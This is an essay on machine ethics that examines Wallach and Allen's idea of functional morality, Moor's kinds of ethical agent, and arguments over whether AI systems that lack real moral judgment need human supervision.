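# Functional morality in artificial systems and the case for human supervision

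## What operational morality, functional morality and human supervision mean

Functional morality is a system's own capacity to assess the morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them, without the full moral agency that people ascribe to normal adults. The term comes from machine ethics, which studies how computers and robots might take moral considerations into account. Wendell Wallach, a lecturer at Yale's bioethics centre, and Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind, set out the idea in their book *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009). They contrasted it with operational morality, in which designers and users settle the moral safeguards in advance and the system itself assesses nothing. They used "artificial moral agent" for a system built to take moral considerations into account in choosing what to do, without implying that it is a moral agent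 in the way a person is.

Some critics argue that such a system only imitates moral judgment and therefore needs human supervision. The strength of this argument depends partly on how a reader understands "autonomy", "agent" and "supervision", each of which has more than one meaning in this literature.

Wallach explained in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that engineers can anticipate the situations a simple system will meet and program a suitable response to each, but a system likely to meet circumstances nobody anticipated needs its own method for evaluating courses of action. Large systems can come to need such a method without anyone intending it. Allen, Wallach and Smit pointed out in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) that hundreds of engineers in separate companies and teams contribute to a complex machine, and that possibly no person or group fully understands how the assembled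 parts will respond to new inputs.

Machines also often act without anyone watching them. Wallach and Allen's book cites the 2003 power blackout in the United States, when control software at power plants started shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to step in. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) mentioned credit card approvals, hospital resource allocation and automatic sentries on national borders as cases where machines were already choosing among options with moral consequences.

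### Two dimensions and three regions

Wallach and Allen classify technologies by their autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is roughly how much a system does without direct human control, and ethical sensitivity is how far it can detect and respond to morally relevant facts. The magazine Yale Scientific, reporting Wallach's account, describes autonomy as what a technology has the power to do and sensitivity as the inputs it can use. Its examples are a hammer, which has neither, and a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace.

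The thermostat is a slightly misleading example because it responds only to temperature, while ethical sensitivity requires responding to what the temperature means for someone. A machine can have many sensors and still lack this sensitivity. A thermostat responds to twelve degrees in the same way whether it is in an empty warehouse or the bedroom of a frail old woman.

On this map, operational morality is the corner where both values are low, full moral agency is the corner where both are high, and functional morality is the large area between them. Allen distinguishes operational from functional morality by the machine's environment. In a relatively closed environment with few options for action, designers can anticipate what the machine will encounter and specify the morally preferable action. In a more open environment, the machine itself has to identify the ethically relevant features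 and choose its action accordingly. Allen uses "functional" mainly to acknowledge that these capacities may fall short of human moral agency, though he leaves open whether there is any limit to what machines could do.

The borders between the regions are gradual. Allen said in the same interview that he and Wallach had not intended "hard and fast distinctions". Both dimensions come in degrees, and designers' foresight also tends to fail a bit at a time. Suppose the makers of a delivery robot have planned for every door, ramp and lift in one hospital, and one afternoon the robot comes upon a patient who has collapsed in the corridor. Its good behaviour in the planned cases is really its makers', but its response to the patient depends entirely on what it can register. A single machine can therefore rely on operational morality for most of the day and need something more for ten minutes. *The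 Conscience Of The Machine*, in Philosophy Now, puts the change at a threshold where engineers can no longer predict how a system will behave with new inputs. That is a fair description of each unforeseen situation, but there is no single date in a product's history when it crosses the threshold.

A system that crosses the threshold needs functional morality, because it can act in ways its designers did not foresee, but it may still have no ethical sensitivity. Allen thought in 2010 that machines were heading this way, because they were operating in more open environments, with more options and without human oversight, while there was relatively little work on giving them matching ethical sensitivity. High autonomy with low sensitivity is the most worrying combination, because the designers' safeguards no longer cover the situation and the machine has nothing to replace them.

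### Four systems on the map

A cash machine is close to the origin. It carries out a few kinds of transaction, on request, in surroundings that its makers know almost completely. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics* (2011), remark that even something this simple raises ethical questions. The bank has answered some of them through the machine's design, which makes it pay out the right sum, check the account and, in many cases, cap the daily withdrawal. But if a customer needs more than the limit tonight to get away from a violent partner, the machine cannot register that and refuses her exactly as it would refuse a thief.

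An aircraft autopilot has far more autonomy but hardly any more ethical sensitivity. It can hold an aircraft on course for hours in changing conditions, making continual adjustments without a pilot approving each one. It tracks quantities such as altitude, speed and heading, which affect the safety of everyone on board. But an ordinary autopilot does not represent these quantities as mattering to anyone, and a passenger's heart attack would not cause it to divert. Wallach and Allen nevertheless place the autopilot within functional morality because of its autonomy.

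By contrast, a program that advises on medical ethics, such as the teaching program MedEthEx, takes in morally relevant facts, for instance that a patient has refused a treatment and how that is likely to harm him. It has almost no autonomy, because a clinician reads the output and decides. But its autonomy depends on the clinician as much as on the program, so it can increase without any change to the software. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* raises the worry that doctors will be uncomfortable ignoring a machine's ethical advice if lawyers can obtain the computer's records, and that relying on the advice in this way will make the program a decision maker in practice.

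Wallach and Allen also count the adviser as a case of functional morality. But if functional morality is a capacity to assess moral features and respond to them, neither the adviser nor the autopilot fits well. The autopilot responds without making any moral assessment, while the adviser makes assessments but doesn't act. Allen's 2010 wording was stricter than the book's map, as it made ethical sensitivity "in combination with autonomy" necessary for functional morality. It is probably best to treat the two systems as borderline cases, since each has only one of the ingredients.

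The fourth system has a good deal of both. It is a language-model agent, a program in which a model trained on very large amounts of text selects actions as well as words. It reads its owner's mail, then writes and sends the replies, in which it can disclose information, make promises, refuse requests or apologise in the owner's name. Its autonomy is high if it sends them without asking. Anyone can write to it about anything, so its environment is much more open than the autopilot's.

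The agent's ethical sensitivity is harder to place. Language models can produce moral assessments that fit the context in open-ended conversation, which earlier systems managed only in narrow domains, if at all. But ethical sensitivity in Wallach and Allen's sense covers both detecting a moral issue and responding to it, so discussing morality well is only part of it. Suppose a man writes to ask for the new address of the owner's sister, and an old thread in the same mailbox shows that she left him because he beat her. An ethically sensitive agent would connect the two messages and withhold the address. A model might answer well when asked in general whether to reveal such an address, and then reveal it anyway because it never processed the old thread or because the request looked like routine correspondence. The agent belongs in the functional region and is clearly more sensitive than the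 autopilot, but it would take experiments to show how much more. It may also rely on operational morality. If the owner blocks all outgoing messages that contain a street address, the agent's own assessment no longer affects whether the address is sent.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed another classification that writers on machine ethics still use. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) starts with ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robotic camel jockeys in Qatar that reduced the exploitation of children. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, as cash machines and aircraft collision warnings do. Explicit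 ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, determine what should be done and work out reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do this too, and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the property of mental states by which they are about something). Normal adult humans are the prime example. An agent can be of more than one kind. Moor recommended that research aim for explicit ethical agents because they would be sophisticated enough to be interesting but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. Czyszczoń (2025) examined whether the typology still has regulatory value under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act.

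The distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents only partly matches the one between operational and functional morality. The cash machine is both implicit and operational, but the autopilot does not fit this pairing. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machines with some ethical theory in their programming, gives the autopilot as an example of an implicit ethical agent because its design has to get passengers to their destination safely, but nobody has explicitly added ethics to its software. Wallach and Allen place the autopilot in the functional region.

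The mismatch arises because Moor's scheme sorts machines by how ethics gets into them and has no axis for autonomy. A program that only gives advice and a robot that distributes hurricane aid with nobody watching could both be explicit ethical agents, but anyone deciding how closely to supervise them would need to tell them apart. The hammer and the watch reveal a problem with Wallach and Allen's map, since a thing can have large moral effects and still lie at its origin. Moor's scheme more clearly separates systems that process moral considerations as such from those that don't, a distinction the map can blur. On that distinction, his verdict on the autopilot seems the better one.

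### Moral effects, moral weighing and blame

People who call a machine moral or immoral may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that its actions have moral effects, which is true of nearly every electrical device. Allen and colleagues give the example of a toaster that catches fire. It does harm, and although nobody blames the toaster, its designers may be at fault.

A stronger claim is that the system weighs moral considerations, meaning that facts about harm, consent or a promise affect what it does. Allen and colleagues think complex automated systems must meet this standard. A system that causes harm in ignorance may be as blameless as the toaster, they argue, but that does little to protect the people it might hurt, so to limit harm it must consider the possible harmful consequences of its actions and choose accordingly. They deliberately put off the question of whether this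 would be genuine morality. They describe the engineering task as getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents, which engineers can pursue without deciding whether computers could have minds, a question on which the three of them disagreed.

The strongest claim is that people can fairly blame the system for what it does. This claim involves full moral agency, the capacity people ascribe to normal adults to judge, to act for moral reasons and to answer for the result. For Brey (2014), the traditional notion covers beings that know right from wrong and freely choose their actions based on their considered moral judgments, so that others can hold them responsible. Tolmeijer and colleagues report a more exacting definition by the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who holds that a moral agent must first be an agent, with intentional mental states that can lead to action. It must also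 be able to choose freely, to deliberate about what it ought to do, and to understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases. Himma holds that all this requires consciousness. A machine could behave impeccably and still not meet any of these definitions, because they all require more than good behaviour.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, whom Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, separate moral accountability from moral responsibility. In their usage, an agent is accountable for anything that it is the source of and that can be morally evaluated, but it is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. The mail agent that gives away the sister's address would be accountable in this sense. Most people mean much more by the word, since they expect an accountable party to explain itself and make amends. Moor makes a similar point when he says that we could hold a robot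 causally responsible and then repair it.

Functional morality lies between merely having moral effects and being open to blame, and animals offer some precedent for it. Allen, who worked on animal cognition before he turned to machines, notes that animals can be quite sensitive to reciprocity in long relationships although, as far as anyone knows, they do not deliberate reflectively. A dog that is gentle with a toddler is responding to something that matters morally, but if it bites, people hold the owner responsible.

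Some critics told Allen that the phrase "artificial moral agent" already encourages people to give up responsibility for their own technology. He took the concern seriously but thought the phrase might have the opposite effect, because it is jarring and so might make users wary of overestimating the machine. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, calls artificial moral agents of the limited kind "functionally moral systems", which avoids the dispute by leaving out the word "agent".

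### Human supervision

Human supervision is any arrangement in which a person can shape, stop or correct what a system in use does. The mail agent can illustrate the main forms. It has a human in the loop if its owner must approve each reply before it is sent. It has a human on the loop if it sends replies by itself while the owner watches the outbox and can halt it. According to Allen and colleagues, London's Central Line had a similar arrangement in 2006, when computers drove the trains through the stations with human drivers still in the cab.

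The owner might instead set terms in advance, which is called anticipatory oversight. The agent may accept routine invitations, must never give out an address, and must refer anything about money or illness to her. On Fridays she reads a sample of what it sent and changes the rules. The rules themselves are operational morality, and the owner supervises by staying in charge of them and revising them when they turn out badly. Meaningful human control is more demanding than any of these arrangements, since it also requires that the system's behaviour respond to the relevant human reasons and that someone who understands the system can answer for it.

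Real arrangements often mix automatic decisions with human supervision, as Allen and colleagues show with a story about Allen's own credit card. He had driven from Texas almost to the Pacific before he tried to buy fuel with the card. The card company's computer detected a purchase nearly 2,000 miles from his home, with no spending along the way, and flagged his account as suspicious. The system refused the purchase automatically, with no human in the loop. An employee later removed the flag, but only because Allen telephoned the company and explained.

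Supervision also changes a system's position on Wallach and Allen's map. They treat independence from direct human oversight as central to autonomy, so requiring the owner to approve every reply lowers the mail agent's autonomy but doesn't change its ethical sensitivity. The rule makes the agent more like the medical adviser, since it can no longer make commitments in her name without her approval.

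A natural compromise is to let the system act alone in easy cases and call for help in hard ones. Allen and colleagues ask whether an autonomous agent should hand over to human controllers when every option it can discern might harm someone, and whether an agent that did so would be autonomous enough for its job. Deciding when to hand over also requires ethical sensitivity. The mail agent can refer the request for the sister's address to its owner only if it can detect that this request is unlike the forty others that morning, or if the owner happens to have written a rule that covers it.

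Waiting for a person is not morally neutral either. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, in response to writers who would forbid machines to act autonomously wherever people disagree about the right course. For example, if an agent holds every reply until its owner wakes up, a friend who writes at two in the morning that he is thinking of killing himself will get no answer until then.

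## The argument that an imitation of moral judgment needs a human supervisor

Many critics of Wallach and Allen accept that engineers could make a machine behave well morally, but object that it would still lack something. Allen met this objection after publishing the essay *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) in the New York Times. The essay set machine ethics the modest aim of making autonomous systems better at adapting their behavior to human norms, without the self-reflection of a full moral agent. In an online forum on the essay, the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh answered that responding to the ethically relevant features of a situation seems to be the domain of human judgment. Many philosophers think such judgment requires abilities that robots don't have, such as consciousness, and Coeckelbergh suggested that it requires emotions too. If that is right, he wrote, "we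 need humans in the loop", preferably wise and morally sensitive ones. In the same forum, Allen (2011) fairly paraphrased this as the view that a functionally moral system would be "such a pale shadow of the real thing" that a human has to stay in the loop.

Coeckelbergh gets from the missing emotions to the human in the loop in a single step. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

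1. A functionally moral system reproduces the results of moral judgment without something that real moral judgment has.
2. This lack makes the system's decisions deficient.
3. Decisions that are deficient in this way may take effect only under the supervision of someone who has what the system lacks.
4. A human supervisor has it and can apply it to the system's decisions.

Therefore, a human must supervise any functionally moral system that people put to use.

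The argument leaves open whether people should use such systems at all. Coeckelbergh also considered building machines with only operational morality, such as a car with a speed limiter. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, thought it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence.

The argument also has a small gap between premise 4 and its conclusion. Premise 4 is that a human has the missing thing, but a human *must* supervise only if nothing else has it. If the missing thing is consciousness, most people will grant that present machines lack it. If it is the ability to notice unusual cases, a second program might supply it, and the argument would then support having a checker, but not necessarily a human one.

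Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 either. The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy made a remark in the same forum that helps to show why. Wise people regret the values they could not promote, and virtuous people regret the duties they had to leave undone, but Dancy saw no need to look for this regret in machines. He thought it enough for a machine to select the appropriate option in each situation, which already asks a great deal, because slight differences between situations can change what is appropriate. So real moral judgment can include something whose absence leaves the decision just as good. (A critic could reply that a nurse who never regrets anything will be slower to look for a way around the dilemma next time. But that is a claim about her later decisions, and it needs evidence.)

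### Three meanings of "deficient"

Critics disagree about what machines lack, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) collects several of their accounts. Stahl holds that computers cannot understand the meaning of the information they process, which suggests that they will make mistakes. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that engineering and programming a robot's capacities undermines the autonomy that moral agency requires, which suggests that its decisions are not really its own. Sparrow and Asaro point out that a computer cannot suffer and so cannot be punished, which suggests that no one will answer for what it does.

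Suppose a program decides which patients in a crowded emergency department see a doctor first. Someone who calls its decisions deficient could mean that it puts the wrong patient first more often than a nurse would. They could mean that it orders the patients well, but that their suffering is not its reason. Or they could mean that if a man dies in the waiting room, his widow has nobody to demand an explanation from.

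If "deficient" means worse than people, researchers would need to test the program and the nurses on the same cases, including strange ones, and count serious errors more heavily than trivial ones. Allen thought that even relatively simple machines would sometimes do no worse than people in morally significant areas, and pointed to software for making treatment decisions for incapacitated patients.

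Evidence that the nurse is the better judge would still not be enough, because premise 4 is about what happens when she supervises. Suppose the program gets 4 of every 100 decisions wrong. If the nurse corrects 2 of these but also overturns 3 correct decisions, there are 5 errors instead of 4. The relevant comparison is therefore between the program with a supervisor and the program without one.

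This meaning is also hard to reconcile with premise 1. If a system reproduces the results of moral judgment in every case, its decisions cannot be worse, whatever it lacks. A critic who thinks they are worse has to say that the system reproduces those results only in some cases, and preferably say where it fails. The most plausible answer is in unfamiliar cases.

If "deficient" means that the system does not decide for moral reasons, a good record proves little, because even a system with a perfect record could be deficient in this sense. The critic needs a theory of what acting for a reason involves and evidence about how the system reaches its decisions. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser take a view of this kind. Premise 3 is then harder to defend, because its defender must explain why a decision made for no moral reason becomes acceptable when someone supervises it. If the nurse considers the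 patients and agrees with the program's order, one can say that the decision is now hers and that she has reasons for it, but it is hard to see what she adds if she presses "confirm" forty times an hour without looking.

If "deficient" means that nobody answers for the decision, the relevant evidence is mostly about people and institutions, including who chose to use the system, what they knew about its risks, and what the law and their jobs require of them. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that people can answer for a system's decisions without controlling each one. She treats using an autonomous system as delegation, so responsibility for a harm lies with both the user who hands over the task and those who designed, constrained and approved the system for it, even if none of them foresaw the harm. They also deserve blame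 if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk. If Porter is right, the hospital can have someone who answers to the widow even though nobody was watching the program that night.

The argument is valid only if "deficient" means the same thing throughout, and its meaning can easily shift. Premise 2 is probably most plausible when it means that the system does not decide for moral reasons, since many people believe this about every existing machine. Premise 3 is more plausible when it concerns bad decisions, or decisions that nobody is accountable for, because these leave someone worse off or without redress. If a critic uses the first meaning to support premise 2 and one of the others to support premise 3, both premises are reasonable but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

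### "As if" and "imitation"

Defenders of functional morality have a similar problem with the phrase "as if". Porter reconstructs Wallach and Allen's case roughly as follows:

1. Programmers can make an autonomous system monitor and assess its actions for their effects on moral patients, meaning beings whom others can wrong.
2. Such a system acts as if it were a moral agent.
3. Acting as if one were a moral agent is enough for functional moral agency.
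4. People should widen the class of moral agents to take in whatever has functional moral agency.

Therefore, the class should include any system programmed in this way.

Porter sees two ways to read "as if" in the second premise. It can mean simulation, in which case the system only imitates a moral agent and the argument gives no grounds for calling it a real one. It can also mean that the system's behaviour is equivalent in structure to a person's, so that its assessment of harm plays the same causal and functional role in its behaviour as a person's assessment does in hers. Porter thinks this second reading might support a claim to genuine moral agency, although much depends on how close the equivalence has to be.

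One objection is that a programmed system only carries out its program, so its behaviour cannot have the same structure as ours. Porter replies that the objection applies better to rule-following automata than to systems that learn. The designers of a learning system give it the capacity to adapt but do not fully determine how it will respond.

Porter also applies her "mosquito test". A mosquito that infects a sleeping child does grave harm but does not act immorally, so any argument that makes the mosquito a moral agent must be flawed. Wallach and Allen's argument passes, because mosquitoes do not evaluate how their behaviour affects anyone. Porter herself wants something deeper than this evaluation. She suggests that a system would act morally if it learned, without explicit training, to put its own goal second to help a person reach hers. She claims only that this is physically possible,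 not that any current system does it.

The word "imitation" is ambiguous in the same way. An actor who plays a surgeon imitates only the look of surgery, while a trainee who imitates her teacher's way of closing a wound actually closes it. In the example of the mail agent, the program might add a sentence about the sister's safety to every refusal, even though information about her safety never affected what it sent. Or the old thread about the beatings might be what stops it from giving out her address. An experimenter could distinguish these two cases by changing the thread so that the sister is eager for her brother to visit, and checking whether the agent then sends the address.

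If the system only simulates judgment, premise 1 of the critics' argument is easy to accept, and there is some reason to expect worse decisions, because a copy of how people usually respond may be accurate in ordinary cases but useless in a case unlike any of them. If the system's structure is equivalent to that of human judgment, it may still lack feeling or consciousness, but critics can no longer assume that it overlooks facts that would have influenced a person. They have to show how the missing feeling makes the decision deficient, and calling the system an imitation doesn't show this.

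### Allen and Wallach's replies

Allen and Wallach answered their critics in the chapter "Moral Machines: Contradiction in Terms or Abdication of Human Responsibility?" (2012), whose title refers to two charges. According to Porter, they described the contradiction charge as the most common objection to their book. The objection is that machines lack some property that full moral agency requires, so it is a conceptual mistake to speak of artificial moral agency at all. They accepted for the sake of argument that machines lack the property, but denied that this makes it a mistake to speak of artificial moral agency, because moral agency comes in degrees, with steps between functional morality and full moral agency.

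This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction, but it does not refute the need for supervision. Someone can believe that moral agency comes in degrees and also that everything below the highest degree needs a supervisor. The reply does weaken the argument somewhat, because if what machines lack is a matter of degree, the need for supervision probably is too, and critics would have to say how much moral agency is enough.

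In reply to the charge of abdication, Wallach and Allen conceded that focusing on the moral abilities of robots and neglecting the social and technical systems around them could add to the confusion about who is responsible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Their book had already warned that companies might promote an independent legal status for their machines to limit their own obligations. But they did not think that calling a machine a moral agent would excuse anyone. They compared the situation to hiring a contract killer, where the person who hires him cannot plead that the killer should have applied his own ethical standards.

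Allen's 2011 essay describes a car parked outside a bar. Engineers could fit a breathalyser that stops anyone over a fixed limit from starting the engine. This is operational morality. The device would treat a driver who simply wants to get home the same as one who had a couple of drinks with dinner and has a four-year-old in the back seat who urgently needs medical care. A more sensitive car could estimate the risk of an accident from current traffic and actuarial tables. Somebody would still have to weigh that risk against the child's need, so Allen proposed a manual override, with the car recording its use in a black box. After an accident, the record would be evidence that the driver had taken responsibility.

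Coeckelbergh took this as an admission that humans belong in the loop, and asked why the car would then need more than operational morality. Allen replied that the example has limited application, because it is fairly obvious who should be in the loop when the car has a passenger but much less obvious for a driverless delivery van. He added that the market may drive out supervised systems because they cost more. He also asked why anyone expects people to insist on a human in the loop for functionally moral systems when they don't insist on one for systems with at best a rudimentary operational morality.

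This is a prediction about what people will demand, but Coeckelbergh's objection was about what they ought to demand, and markets drive out many things that people ought to keep. Allen's question can be turned into a better argument, though. If it is acceptable for machines with almost no moral capacity to run unsupervised, then the lack of real moral judgment is not enough to make supervision obligatory.

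### Does the lack of moral agency explain the need for supervision?

A cash machine lacks every part of full moral agency, yet it pays out money all night without anyone watching. One reply is that the bank does supervise it, through withdrawal limits, audits and a telephone number for complaints. This is correct if supervision includes anticipatory oversight, so the example shows only that a machine's lack of moral agency does not by itself call for a person in the loop or on the loop.

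Their other answer is that the argument concerns machines that make moral judgments, and the cash machine makes none. But suppose the bank improves its software so that the machine can detect when a customer needs extra money to escape from a violent partner. It would be odd if the old machine could run alone and the new one needed a supervisor just because it was more sensitive to customers' needs. If the new one does need a supervisor, the better explanation is that the bank has also given it discretion to exceed the withdrawal limit, and someone might exploit that.

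People also supervise full moral agents, as senior doctors do with junior doctors and officers do with soldiers. A junior doctor needs supervision because she has wide powers over patients, may not yet recognise which symptom matters, and can kill someone by mistake, not because she lacks a conscience. Soldiers' moral agency also lets them act as a check on their officers. Sharkey cites Matthias's point that a soldier can refuse an immoral command, whereas the "ethical governor", a proposed software check on the use of force by military robots, cannot question the commands it receives.

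These examples show that even full moral agents can need supervision. This does not refute the critics, whose argument requires only that anything without full moral agency needs supervision. But it does show that people supervise for other reasons too, and those reasons may also explain the cases involving machines.

The most likely of these grounds is that a system's autonomy can exceed its ethical sensitivity, meaning its ability to notice what matters morally. Supervision then becomes important if the stakes are high. This explains why the cash machine can run alone, since it can do very little and the bank caps the loss. It also explains why the junior doctor's supervisors can step back as her judgment catches up with her powers. Wallach and Allen had a similar fear. According to Philosophy Now's review of *Moral Machines*, they predicted that within a few years a computer system would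 cause a catastrophe by making a decision independent of human oversight.

Porter makes the mismatch more precise by dividing autonomy into independence from direct human intervention, from continuous human oversight and from explicit human instruction. Each kind removes a chance for a person to notice what the system missed. A delivery robot that chooses its own route is independent of instruction, but someone can still watch it. If nobody does, only the robot's own sensitivity protects the patient who has collapsed in the corridor.

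The two explanations imply different ways to reduce the need for supervision. If the mismatch is the problem, engineers can reduce it by making the system more sensitive or giving it less to do. If the problem is that machines don't act for moral reasons, greater sensitivity won't help unless they also begin to act for such reasons. To separate the two explanations, one would have to imagine a program and a nurse with the same powers and equally good records in both ordinary and strange cases, and ask whether only the program needs a supervisor. Since their decisions are equally good, anyone who says yes must think either that the reasons matter in themselves or that nobody answers for the program.

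The mismatch does not explain everything. Officers command experienced soldiers as well as new ones, partly to coordinate them and partly because a state wants to control its use of force. There may also be decisions that no machine should make, however sensitive it is. *Moral Machines Guru takes moral high ground on autonomous weapons*, published by ICRAC, a campaign group for robot arms control, reports that Wallach himself came to regard autonomous weapons as evil in themselves. If he is right, a lower error rate would not make them acceptable. The mismatch still seems to be the better general explanation, but the critics' argument may hold for a few kinds of decision.

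### Supervising a system and approving its decisions

The claim that a human must supervise is much weaker than the claim that a human must approve each decision. Coeckelbergh wrote of humans in the loop, and Allen's remarks about cost and delivery vans are most damaging to the demand for approval of each decision. A company that runs a thousand vans could not afford to have a person approve every turn, but it could pay a few people to set the rules, watch for alarms and stop a van that behaves strangely.

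Google's early self-driving cars illustrate the difference between supervising a machine and approving its decisions. According to Allen's essay, they needed intervention by a human co-pilot about once every 1,000 miles. Over that distance a car makes a huge number of decisions about speed, lanes and spacing. The co-pilot supervised all of them in the sense that he could take over, but he approved almost none. Allen noted a similar change in military language, where "man on the loop" was replacing "man in the loop" because machines had to adjust to local conditions faster than distant operators could respond.

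Premise 3 is only that deficient decisions may take effect "under" a suitable supervisor, and what this requires depends on the deficiency. If the decisions are worse, the right arrangement is the one that prevents the most harm for the resources it uses, which might be a weekly check of a sample. If nobody answers for them, it may be enough that an identifiable person accepted the terms of use and has the power to change them. The strongest case for approving each decision is that every moral decision needs someone who makes it for a reason, but this isn't conclusive, because people can also have reasons for a policy. A ward manager who lets relatives visit dying patients at any hour has a moral reason for every such visit, including visits while she is asleep.

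Critics who argue that supervision should include approval must also show that some decisions will go wrong in ways that no rule, sample or alarm would catch in time, and that a person who had to approve each one would catch them. This is plausible when the mail agent is about to reveal the sister's address, since nobody can take the address back on Friday. It is much less plausible for the forty routine replies the agent sends that morning, and an owner who has just approved all forty may not read the next one carefully.

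## Whether a system can judge well without understanding or feeling

Critics who call a functionally moral system an imitation often mean that it will make worse decisions than a person would. This is a claim about moral competence, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and produce judgments that suit the context. The paper also considers a stronger definition that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Current language models have no moral competence under that definition, but this does not determine how good their decisions are.

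If an old man refuses the heart medicine that a care robot brings him, the robot can accept the refusal, remind him later, try to persuade him or call a nurse. Sharkey describes programs that Michael and Susan Anderson and their colleagues built for simplified versions of this choice. One program, MedEthEx, learned from cases that people had already decided in ways its makers considered correct. It derived the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the patient is not deciding fully autonomously and accepting the refusal would either do any harm or forgo a great benefit. A related program, EthEl, ran on a small Nao robot and decided whether to remind a patient to take a medicine and whether to report a refusal to an overseer.

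The old man's medicine is a diuretic, which will make him need the toilet often until early afternoon, and his brother's funeral is at eleven. A good nurse would probably suggest that he take the tablet when he gets home.

### Rules and particular cases

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot exercise moral judgment because nobody can reduce it to rules. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but the argument applies to any machine. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots?*, sets it out roughly as follows:

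1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.

Therefore, no machine can exercise moral judgment.

Purves and his colleagues focus mostly on the second premise. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who thought that however subtle a moral code was, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

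The care robot shows why this is plausible. If it follows the MedEthEx principle and classes the man as fully autonomous, it accepts his refusal, and he misses a tablet he would have taken at three o'clock. If it classes his autonomy as impaired by grief, it argues with him as he dresses for the funeral. The programmers could add an exception for funerals, but they would soon need others for long bus journeys and visits from grandchildren. These exceptions would need further exceptions, for instance if he is already so breathless that he might not get through the service.

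Replacing the detailed rules with a few general values does not solve the problem. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that it is impossible in principle to state a rule that nobody could misinterpret. Even "do not harm" can be misinterpreted, because someone has to judge what counts as harm in each new case.

The first premise is much weaker, because "codifiable" has two meanings. It can mean that someone with no moral judgment could get the right answers by applying a written list of principles, or only that some computation would produce them. McDowell's argument is about written principles, but a machine needs only a computation. A neural network trained on examples runs step by step, and none of its steps has to be a moral principle. Purves and his colleagues rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence,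 who held that a discrete list of instructions could never reproduce people's tacit knowledge. Danaher replied that machine learning might get around this problem, since programmers would only tell the machine how to draw its own principles from a large set of cases. He also thought the claims about what machines can never do were too uncertain to support an argument meant to cover all future machines.

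Purves and his colleagues also cite the philosopher Jonathan Dancy for the second premise, but his comments in the forum on Allen's essay count against the first. Dancy observed that there are no general criteria for negligence, yet people who understand the concept can tell case by case whether someone was negligent. For this reason, he thought American law was right to leave the question to juries. If people can do this without principles, it is a mistake to require a machine to have them, so Dancy asked only that it select the appropriate option in each situation. He suggested that connectionist machines, which learn by adjusting the connections in a network, might learn from earlier cases much as children do under guidance. Engineers might then copy the resulting skill into another machine, which nobody can do with a child.

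Allen agreed with most of this. He saw the principles of ethical theories as rules of thumb, which point to features that mattered in one case and might matter in the next. He did not think any higher principle could settle conflicts between these principles. But he understood Dancy to say that nobody has any idea how to build machines with subtle judgment, and that people should not try. Dancy answered that he had said this only about machines that follow moral principles in the right way. He thought engineers who understood the task that way would be attempting the impossible.

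Language models are closer to Dancy's suggestion than to a written code. A model can draw on what many people have written about skipping a diuretic before a long outing, so nobody has to give it an exception for funerals. The anti-codifiability argument therefore does not show that a system that learns from examples must judge badly.

But the examples a system learns from may themselves reflect poor judgment. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports an objection to Delphi, a system trained on many people's verdicts about short descriptions of actions. The objection is that the average of moral judgments often reflects the majority view or the status quo, and being the average doesn't make it correct. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) draws a parallel with arithmetic, where a system could excel at reproducing common human errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers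 smaller. If the nurses in the robot's examples habitually pressed old people to comply, the robot would probably press them too.

A wider range of examples would help. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) suggests that a model could learn from far more varied social and ethical circumstances than any one person meets, although it could not be an impartial judge if it had no information from outside our society. Learned judgment is also harder to inspect than written rules. A careful reader might spot the funeral problem in the rules, but to find it in a trained network, someone would have to think of testing a funeral.

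### Noticing what matters

Joris Graff's 2024 argument concerns an earlier stage of judgment, when an agent notices what there is to weigh. Graff calls this skill moral sensitivity. It is the practical ability, which nobody can write down as a code, to recognise which features of a situation are morally relevant and how they are relevant. He takes the idea from McDowell, David Wiggins, Stuart Hampshire and Martha Nussbaum, who all drew on Aristotle. His argument runs roughly as follows:

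1. An agent needs moral sensitivity to reach the right decisions in a wide range of situations.
2. Systems that follow fixed rules are too rigid to respond properly to everything that moral sensitivity reveals, because the relevant factors differ in kind from one situation to another.
3. Systems that learn from examples are liable to generalise from them in undesirable ways, because they do not share the form of life that lets people learn properly from moral examples.
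4. The main kinds of artificial moral agent that engineers have proposed either follow fixed rules or learn from examples.

Therefore, artificial moral agents are unlikely to have full moral competence.

"Form of life" is Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared activities and reactions that give words and rules their sense. A boy whose mother scolds him for laughing at a man who slipped on the ice understands what was wrong with laughing, rather than concluding that ice is a serious subject, because he has fallen over in front of people himself. The third premise is also an answer to Dancy's comparison with children, since a machine could receive the same examples as a child and learn something different from them.

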